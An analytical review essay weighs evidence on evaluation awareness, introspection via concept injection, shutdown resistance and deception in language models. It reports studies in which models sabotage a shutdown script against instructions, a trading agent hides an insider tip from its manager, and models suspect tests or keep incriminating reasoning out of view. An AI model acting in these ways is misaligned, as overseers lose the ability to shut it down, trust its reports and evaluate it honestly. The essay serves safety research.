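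The best score on the four groups was 0.622, for Gemma-3-1B, one of the smallest models. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 0.329, so far below 0.5 that it must have systematically rated real use as more test-like than tests. With 5,733 prompts, neither score is likely to be due to chance. Some models are therefore responding to other differences between the groups, which can move scores above or below 0.5, so Gemma-3-1B's score is not good evidence of remaining awareness.

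### Signals that survive rewriting

Even a neutral paraphrase of the prompts significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models on a separate set of questions about whether a prompt came from a test. The average change was about 5 percentage points.

But a probe seemed to remain accurate when rewritten prompts made a model's answers less accurate. Gemma-2-9B was right 57.5% of the time with the original prompts. Its accuracy dropped to 42.7% when the experimenters put a sentence before every prompt stating that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and to 33.8% with a longer version, which added that training would modify an AI that failed to comply. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of about 0.99 in both cases. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites damage the model's answer but leave its representation of the context intact.

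The experiment supports much less than that. Gemma had just received a statement that it was in a test, so calling more prompts tests was a sensible response. With the shorter statement, its accuracy on the test prompts rose by 27.5 points, and all of the loss in accuracy came from the real-use prompts. The original prompt also still followed the statement, so the probe could use any difference in wording or layout between the two groups. Its success therefore doesn't show that the signal is independent of format.

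Testing probes on Devbunova's four groups is a better check. Nayan and colleagues did this for ten Gemma models, with probes trained on separate pairs of prompts, much like Nguyen's. In each model's best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, so some signal remained after controlling for format. But the average over all layers was only about 0.51, and the best layer ranged from the 2nd to the 47th. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. The remaining signal may also come from the difference in sources that makes the paired probe hard to interpret.

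To find out whether a model uses the signal, the experimenters pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards "test" in three layers at once. Its AUROC on the transcripts dropped from 0.676 to 0.552, while a push of the same size in a random direction gave 0.685. Pushing away from "test" gave a less clear result. The AUROC fell to 0.601, but it also fell to 0.608 with the random direction reversed, so most of that loss had nothing to do with evaluation awareness. However, the push away from "test" made Llama call fewer transcripts tests, while the random push made it call more of them tests.

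Pushing Llama along the direction towards "test" made harmful requests succeed 7.5 points more often. But when the experimenters wrote in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points across 35 models. If the direction represented a belief about being tested, we would expect both changes to move compliance the same way. The direction clearly affects what Llama does, but it may not represent that belief.

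### Whether the parts go together

If evaluation awareness were a single ability, a model that scored well on one measure of it should tend to score well on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found that only 1 of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Success on Needham's transcripts correlated at −0.18 with success on the four groups and at −0.11 with the strength of the probe's signal.

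They infer that evaluation awareness consists of at least three loosely connected abilities, but weak correlations can have a more ordinary cause. On the four groups, many models were close to chance or responding to the wrong features, so their ranking is weak evidence of which models are better at spotting tests. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, so the comparison could easily miss a modest link. The comparison does show that one of these scores can't be used as a substitute for another.

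The exception was that models better at identifying test transcripts changed their compliance less when the experimenters varied the framing of a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79). Model size doesn't explain this correlation, which also holds among instruction-trained models alone. If the models best at spotting tests were the ones adjusting their behaviour to them, the correlation should be positive. More thorough safety training might make models both better at identifying tests and less sensitive to framing, though the study doesn't test that.

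The framing results further weaken a simple explanation based on awareness. On average, the 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests as originally written, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Both framings made models more cautious, even though the first suggests a test and the second suggests there isn't one. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters has this effect.

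*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a probe's score for a prompt with whether the model then says that it is in a test, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probes separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. An AI judge found no sign of stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The correlation between probe score and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce.

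Pushing activations along the probe's direction did make models mention tests more. In Qwen3-8B, the judge's rating rose by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can influence what a model says about being tested, even though the activation's value along it without steering hardly predicts what the model says. Heidari and colleagues built their probes from pairs matched for style and length, but their benchmark prompts and real chats still differed in topic, style and length. The score of 0.7 is therefore much more open to Devbunova's objection than the steering result is.

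### What format doesn't explain in current models

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. Much of the recent evidence comes from long conversations and tasks with tools, which have no lettered options that would reveal the test.

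Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated user who talks to the model over many months and becomes heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting seeing a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates activations into ordinary language described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.

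Benchmark layout can't explain this case. Some other cue might, such as the stilted style of a simulated user, but noticing that a conversation is synthetic is a fairly good way of recognising a test. The bigger weakness is the translation tool, because Karvonen and colleagues' tests of such tools mean that its descriptions are only suggestive evidence of what caused the good conduct. Anthropic also had an AI investigator look for gaps between what the model said and what its activations seemed to contain, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is. The same search found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

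Models also write explicitly that they may be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than earlier Anthropic models. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It advises reading the alignment results with evaluation awareness in mind.

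Such statements are better evidence than a probe that may only track layout, because the model applies the concept of a test to its own situation. But a rate like 41.1% doesn't measure the ability to tell tests from real use unless we also know how often the model says the same thing to real users. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B classified 78.7% of Needham's test transcripts as tests, but it also classified 67.1% of the real ones that way. A model that suspects a test everywhere isn't good at recognising one, although its suspicion could still affect its behaviour.

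A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of stated awareness could therefore mean that a model rarely suspects a test, or that it suspects one and doesn't write that down.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for treating whether awareness changes behaviour as a separate question from whether a model recognises a test and whether it says so. The direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took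 covert actions. In another experiment, on open reasoning models, similar changes had at most a small effect on answers. The format of the prompt can't explain any effect of these changes, because the experimenters changed only the reasoning.

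## Introspective reports and the search for a shallow cause

Language models often describe their own inner states, writing for example that they feel curious, are unsure of an answer, or have no feelings. If such a report depends on the state it describes, the model is introspecting, at least in a minimal sense. But the model may write the same words only because its training data contained similar sentences.

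Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock denial of consciousness to its source by searching the training data of two families of small open models. The denial was almost absent from the huge text collections that the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for a later stage. A model trained to deny being conscious would do so whatever its inner state, so its denial is not evidence about that state. Šekrst points out that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

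The text in front of the model can be an equally shallow source of its introspective reports. In one type of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to predict the group for new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers given only the words matched the model's accuracy. These classifiers are the same kind of cue-only baseline that exposed BERT's reliance on word cues. When the researchers made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common group.

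### Concept injection

An experimenter can avoid both problems by changing the model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called *concept injection*.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting *vector*, a list of numbers, represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations of one layer while the model read the question and wrote its answer.

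A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. With nothing injected, they never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, far below 20%.

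Most trials failed. In one trial, injecting "ocean" led the model to deny detecting anything and then add, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections produced nonsense. The explanation in the prompt also mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

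Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than simply translating the state into words. For example, if someone stimulates the concept of love while a model is completing "I am thinking about", the model may write "love" without having recognised its own state.

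Lindsey had no direct evidence for the last criterion. The indirect evidence is that an urge to write "bread" wouldn't obviously make a model answer "yes" when asked whether anything was injected. But several shallow causes might produce that answer.

### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. If so, it should also make the model answer "yes" more often to questions unrelated to injected thoughts.

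Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far an injection moved the model's preference from "no" towards "yes". By this measure, Llama detected the strongest injections into its earliest layer 97.3% of the time. But the same injections moved its answers to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" about as far, by 3.22 units compared with 3.19. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Llama also started with a preference of 3.96 units for "no", so even the strongest injections would not usually have changed its answer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for the same model.

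The push therefore completely explains away Llama's apparent detection, but it explains the results for larger models much less well. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions under injection and saw no increase in "yes" answers. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried 20 such questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injected trials per question. Both models still answered "no" to nearly all the questions they had answered "no" to without an injection. The main exception was a question about whether the model had a special interest in fruits, where Qwen's answer changed to "yes" in 22.7% of trials.

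The result was less reassuring when they kept the format of the original experiment but made its content absurd. They told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and asked whether he was doing so now. Without an injection, Qwen always said no. With one, it said yes in up to 12% to 16% of trials, depending on the injection's strength. Qwen detected real injections 30% to 60% of the time, so a bias toward yes of this size could explain away between a fifth and a half of those detections, but not the rest.

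Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A push towards "yes" cannot explain these results, because it does not help in choosing between sentences. Llama could do these tasks only when the injection was in the first few layers, but there it was clearly sensitive to something about its own altered activations.

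### Reading its own answer

A model injected with the concept of bread might also write an out-of-place sentence about bread and infer from that sentence that someone had tampered with it. In that case, it would report the injection only after the concept had appeared in its answer, and it couldn't detect an injection that ended before the answer began.

Lindsey saw this pattern with injections into later layers. In one trial Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of describing its mental state, and then corrected itself. Lindsey scored such answers as failures. In the successful trials, Claude claimed to detect the injection before its answer contained anything unusual for it to read.

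Other researchers ruled out the possibility that the model detects an injection from its own steered text. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, never let their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write any text while an injection was active. The model could still detect injections, though how often depended heavily on the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald switched off the injection at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-235B. The detection rate hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The model therefore wasn't relying on its own answer to detect the injection, but steering during the answer explains much of its success at naming the concept.

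The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it write about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 another way to write about it by asking the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

### A prompt that looks wrong

Lederman and Mahowald tested a subtler explanation, which they call *probability matching*. A model steered towards bread assigns high probability to text about bread. It therefore assigns low probability to the prompt, which is about neural networks, and to its own earlier reply, which is "Ok." The model could infer from these low probabilities that something is wrong. They compare this to realising that you are drunk because the room seems to be spinning.

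If the model is judging the prompt, it should find the same conversation equally suspicious when another model takes part in it. In a test of this, steered models read a transcript in which a researcher talked to a fictional second model, and were asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence of one, but steered models often said yes, while unsteered models never did. Either probability matching or a push towards "yes" could produce these answers, and the mechanism responsible probably also contributes to what the models report about themselves.

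But the models usually made the claim more often about themselves. The gap reached 51 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. These rates count only coherent answers, and for Llama the analysis included settings in which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. The gap shrank and sometimes reversed when the injection was in Qwen's later layers.

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether the models were only more willing to attribute strange states to themselves than to others. They replaced "Ok." with the injected word, such as "Blood." If an unsteered model judged itself by the oddness of the conversation, it should now report an injection in itself. Neither model ever did, though Qwen reported one in the fictional model in 58% of trials and Llama did so in 29%. A steered model that judged itself this way should find "Blood." less surprising than "Ok." and so report fewer injections in itself,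 but both models reported more.

They took these results as evidence that models have some direct access to their internal states, but later lost confidence in that reading, for reasons they give in an appendix. The prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they made the long prompt about the model itself, detection of early-layer injections dropped to roughly the level for the other model. When they wrote a short prompt about another model, the detection rate rose considerably, although it often remained below the rate for the model itself.

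Prompt length thus weakens their original argument, just as a shortcut weakens a test score as evidence of competence. But it doesn't show that the models infer injections from the prompt, since a longer text might make an internal signal harder to use. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to trace the signal through the model.

### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and used a tool that splits each later layer's computation into simpler features.

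Features called *gates* promote the answer "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they become less active as an injection gets stronger. *Evidence carriers*, which are features in earlier layers, respond to the injection and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, and each responds to only some injections. For example, one carrier that responds to an injection of "granite" normally responds to geological terms, while others respond to interjections in informal writing.

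Macar and colleagues then switched the gates' activity between ordinary and injected runs. The table shows how often Gemma reported an injected thought.

| | Gates as in an injected run | Gates as in an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injected | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Nothing injected | Up to 25.1% | 0% |

The gates clearly help cause the report, but they don't account for all of it. Gemma still detected some injections with the gates at their ordinary level, and copying the gates' activity into an ordinary run produced fewer reports than a real injection did.

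A simple push towards "yes" can't explain the data, although turning off a default "No" sounds similar. If an injection worked by pointing towards "yes", the opposite injection should point towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting, and injected the difference between the two in each direction. Gemma detected the injections in both directions for 23.3% of pairs. Disabling the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" also made no meaningful difference. A more complicated push could still work through the gates if they also controlled the answers to unrelated questions. The answers that Opus, Qwen and the larger Llama gave to unrelated questions count against this for those models, though Qwen's answers about the cow suggest that the effect isn't limited to questions about the model itself.

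The default "No" comes from training. Before assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so a "yes" was no evidence that a thought was present. These false alarms almost disappeared in another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, when developers trained it to prefer some answers to others.

But this kind of training can keep a model from reporting an injection it has detected. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model saying it notices nothing is weak evidence that no internal signal exists.

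Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division of labour in three smaller models. They marked ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to answer with a position or "none". The models located between 44% and 66% of the injections on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The experimenters raised these figures by using only the 300 concepts that were easiest for each model.

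A set of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it named. When Zou and colleagues made those later heads attend to a different word, the model most often named that word's position instead. Detecting only that the prompt was odd would not lead the model to name any particular word, so probability matching can't easily explain this result.

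### Detection without content

The evidence that models can identify the injected concept is much weaker. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat the word as a default, since it gives it a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". If the model had partial information about the concept, its wrong answers should at least be related to it.

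The timing of the answers also suggests that Qwen was guessing. With injections in its early layers, a wrong concept typically appeared about 12 words into the answer. The right one took longer, up to about 43 words on average, as though continued steering had to pull the model away from its default. Lederman and Mahowald also tested 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength several times each, and Qwen named the concept correctly every time for only nine of them.

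The circuit in Gemma is consistent with this account. To test naming separately, Macar and colleagues began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then had it name the concept. Gemma named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time. Returning the gates to their ordinary level had cut detection by about three quarters, but it reduced correct naming only to 46.2%. Naming thus seems to depend on largely separate mechanisms from detection, and an injection that makes a model more likely to write "bread" can produce the right word even if the model doesn't know it has been altered.

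Lindsey's 20% success rate is therefore stronger evidence that Claude could detect a change than that it could identify the change. Claude did name the concepts correctly in those trials, and it may be better at identifying them than Qwen. But the injection continued while Claude wrote, so it is still a good explanation that the injection directly made Claude more likely to write the word.

The injected content affects whether a model notices the injection, even if little information about that content gets into the report. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were much stronger than the concepts it usually detected, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials. So when Lederman and Mahowald call the detection mechanism "content-agnostic", this can't mean that a model notices every disturbance of the same size equally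 well.

### Whether detection alone is introspection

Singh and colleagues think that noticing an anomaly isn't enough to count as introspection. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt began with text such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary injection test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the experimenters offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports seem to depend on whether something is unusual, regardless of its source.

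On a strong definition of introspection, a model must represent its own states as states, with content like "my normal representation was manipulated". A hypothetical program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections reliably, but nobody would say that it was monitoring its own mind.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change is introspective access as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. The size of the injected vector alone doesn't explain their results either, because the models did worse than chance at locating injections of random vectors of the same size. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that human introspection may work similarly, citing an influential 1977 account by the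 psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, people notice that something unusual is happening in their minds but make up an explanation of what it is.

The obsession experiment undercuts the claim that models recognise injections in particular, but it doesn't settle whether they can introspect. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably changes its internal state too, so its report that something is unusual may be accurate even though the model is wrong about the source. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, and they are careful not to conclude that models can't introspect.

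Much of the remaining disagreement is about what range of tasks the competence should cover. If the competence is only the ability to register that one's internal state is abnormal, the gates and evidence carriers are part of how Gemma does this, so finding them doesn't debunk it. But they account for very little of the broader ability to know what one is thinking.

Even this modest ability is far from universal. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters on several kinds of internal change, and none could report the changes better than chance. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, probes detected them from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations did contain information about them. Zou and colleagues studied models of similar size, but had chosen the layer, strength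 and concepts that worked best.

Models may be better at reporting what they have learned than what someone has just injected into them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to features like noise and price. The model saw the choices but not the weights. Early in training it already chose well, but the weights it stated correlated only about 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later the correlation reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not have worked them out from common sense.

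Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, at 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But every accurate reporter started from the same late stage of training and every inaccurate one from the same early stage, so some other difference between those stages could explain the result.

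## Shutdown resistance and deception: innocent explanations of alarming behaviour

People disagree about why a model sabotages its own shutdown or lies about a stock trade, but not about whether it is able to. The probability calculation here is therefore about a suspected motive, such as a wish to survive or an intention to mislead, instead of a competence. The benign mechanism is an innocent reason for the behaviour rather than a shallow way of producing it.

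### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. A model works through a series of easy maths problems by typing commands on a computer. Partway through, it receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut the computer down. The model can ask anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it can disable the script that carries out the shutdown. In some versions, the model is told in advance to allow the shutdown.

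*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged shutdown to finish their tasks. Sabotage rates varied widely across models and prompts, and reached 97% in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rates also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions.

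In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a more ordinary cause than a survival drive. They built a similar environment and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after the shutdown message. When Gemini resisted, it typically wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. The user had asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more.

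They then varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 trials for each version.

| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions say that allowing a shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
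| The shutdown request comes after Gemini has finished the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as resistance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. The low figure in the first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini committed sabotage 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

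OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. With no resistance in 1,000 trials, the true rate for Gemini is very probably below 0.3%. Like the edits that CHIVE makes, changing the instructions is an intervention, so the results are good evidence that unclear priorities caused the resistance in these three models. (The new wording also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini sometimes did nothing in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may come from that.)

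### How much this says about a survival drive

A model with a survival drive might still obey a clear instruction, so full compliance is evidence only against drives strong enough to override that instruction. Suppose that after seeing Palisade's results, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a survival drive, and a 50% chance that such a drive would make the model resist shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials with clear instructions. Full compliance in those trials would lower the probability of a survival drive from 20% to 11%. If the chance of seeing resistance were only 10%, full compliance would lower it only to 18%.

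Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a warning about replacement to try to bring out a survival drive, but they added it only to the instructions that already produced full compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been more revealing, because even a mild drive could have shifted some borderline cases toward resistance.

The last row of the table is better evidence. That version returned to the unclear instructions and changed only the timing, so Gemini no longer had a task to protect. It had as much reason as before to protect itself, but it never resisted. Gemini could still have a self-preservation drive that is too weak to outweigh a plain request to shut down.

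*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), uses this dispute as an example of a missing control. They describe Palisade's study as investigating self-preservation without separating it from simpler causes. That is a little unfair to Schlatter and colleagues, whose paper's title names the unfinished task as the cause.

### Replies to the innocent explanation

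One reply is that some models still resisted when Palisade tried instructions that gave the shutdown priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found that these worked less well than their own wording. They took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to instructions. That is reasonable, but it also limits how much their explanation covers. They tested only three models, and a vague prompt isn't enough to explain a 97% resistance rate under an explicit instruction. Conflicting priorities may still be involved, since "do not interfere with the shutdown" doesn't cancel "finish the problems".

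There are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can probably find one that produces almost any behaviour, or one that removes it. How hard each side searched is therefore part of the evidence. Palisade says it came across the resistance almost immediately.

A deeper objection is that wanting to finish the task isn't an innocent cause. AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because the goal would be harder to achieve afterwards. This is called *instrumental convergence*, and it doesn't require the system to value survival for its own sake. On this view, the drive to finish the task is how the worrying behaviour comes about, just as rotations were how Nanda's small network added, so it isn't a competing explanation.

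The answer to this objection depends on where the goal comes from. If a model resists shutdown only because a user gave it a task, the user can prevent this by adding that shutdown comes first. A goal the model carried from one conversation to the next would be much harder to control. But people who worry about instrumental convergence doubt that anyone can list every forbidden shortcut in advance. An instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop a model from taking another drastic step to finish its task. They also expect training on longer tasks to make models more persistent.

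Finally, a behaviour that stops on request may still have had the suspected cause. Someone who badly wants to keep talking at a meeting will usually stop when the chair insists. Likewise, a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it but give more weight to a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results fit this account as well as simple confusion.

The two sides now agree on more than their argument suggests. Palisade's researchers accept that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, that their wording isn't a general remedy, and that a model working on its own could do real damage by misreading an instruction. They class that danger as an accident rather than as a model pursuing its own agenda. The two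 sides still disagree mainly about how worrying it is when a model resists shutdown to complete a task.

### Four mistakes about deception

Inferring deception from behaviour raises the same question of motive but takes more steps. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it outputs a statement that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it adds that it will tell the user or hide the trade. A quarter of the time, the output is that it will make the trade and hide it. The second coin's result doesn't depend on the first coin's or on what the user will believe, even though the output looks like a plan to deceive.

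Shkolnikov counts an output as deceit only if it misrepresents what the system knows and the system intends both to mislead someone and to achieve some objective. People can make mistakes at four points when concluding that an output is deceitful.

| Mistake | What the evidence shows | What people wrongly infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model later reports a choice or a reason | It had already made that choice, or had that reason |
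| Selection misattribution | The model gave a false answer | It preferred the false answer |
| Utility misattribution | It preferred the false answer | It did so because misleading someone would bring an advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | It acted deceptively in a new situation | It came up with the deceptive strategy itself |

The main example is a stock-trading experiment that Jérémy Scheurer and his colleagues first ran on GPT-4. The model played a trading agent under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip, often traded on it, and then concealed the tip from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov rebuilt parts of the experiment with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model scores each possible next word, and the software then picks one, often partly at random. With open models, an experimenter can read the scores before the software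 picks.

If we ask the trading agent afterwards why it hid the tip, it may make up an explanation on the spot. Shkolnikov showed this problem with a simpler game, in which models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model's state was also the same, and no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. Yet when asked later, the models named options all over the list. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the conversation, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep to a choice but had not made one in the original game.

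The agent may also have given its false answer by chance. To test this, Shkolnikov showed the models factual records, such as an equipment log, and asked simple questions about them. When the software that randomly selects an answer could pick the false one, it did so about one time in five, even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. However, the false answer could be picked in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. Random selection can therefore explain an occasional lie, but it is unlikely to explain a model that lies most of the time.

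Next, Shkolnikov tested whether the preference for hiding the tip depended on being able to mislead the manager, Amy. In one version Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't fool her. In the other she knew only what the report told her. The preference for concealment was higher in the second version, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is evidence for a deceptive mechanism, because neither random selection nor a general tendency to say "no" would depend on what Amy knows. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

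Telling the agent to maximise returns also made it conceal more, even when concealment would lose the gains. Concealment rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when it preserved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it lost them. If the models were simply pursuing profit, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the checks did not adequately confirm that the models had registered the payoffs.

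Finally, Shkolnikov tested where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov gave the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip, and in another version also told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Spelling out this tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models were much more likely to follow a deceptive script than to work out the same strategy from the incentives, although the experiment doesn't show that they can't work one out.

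Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments can show that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself, and knows of no other experiment that does. This standard may be impossible to meet. Everything a model does comes from its training and its input, so "it got the strategy from elsewhere" fits any behaviour, as does "it only multiplies matrices". Knowing where a strategy came from is useful if it helps predict when the model will use it again, but it makes little difference to Amy. Shkolnikov agrees that deception without such an objective can still do harm.

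### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, is repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often a suitable combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and when Terrace went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, as Hans's questioners had done.

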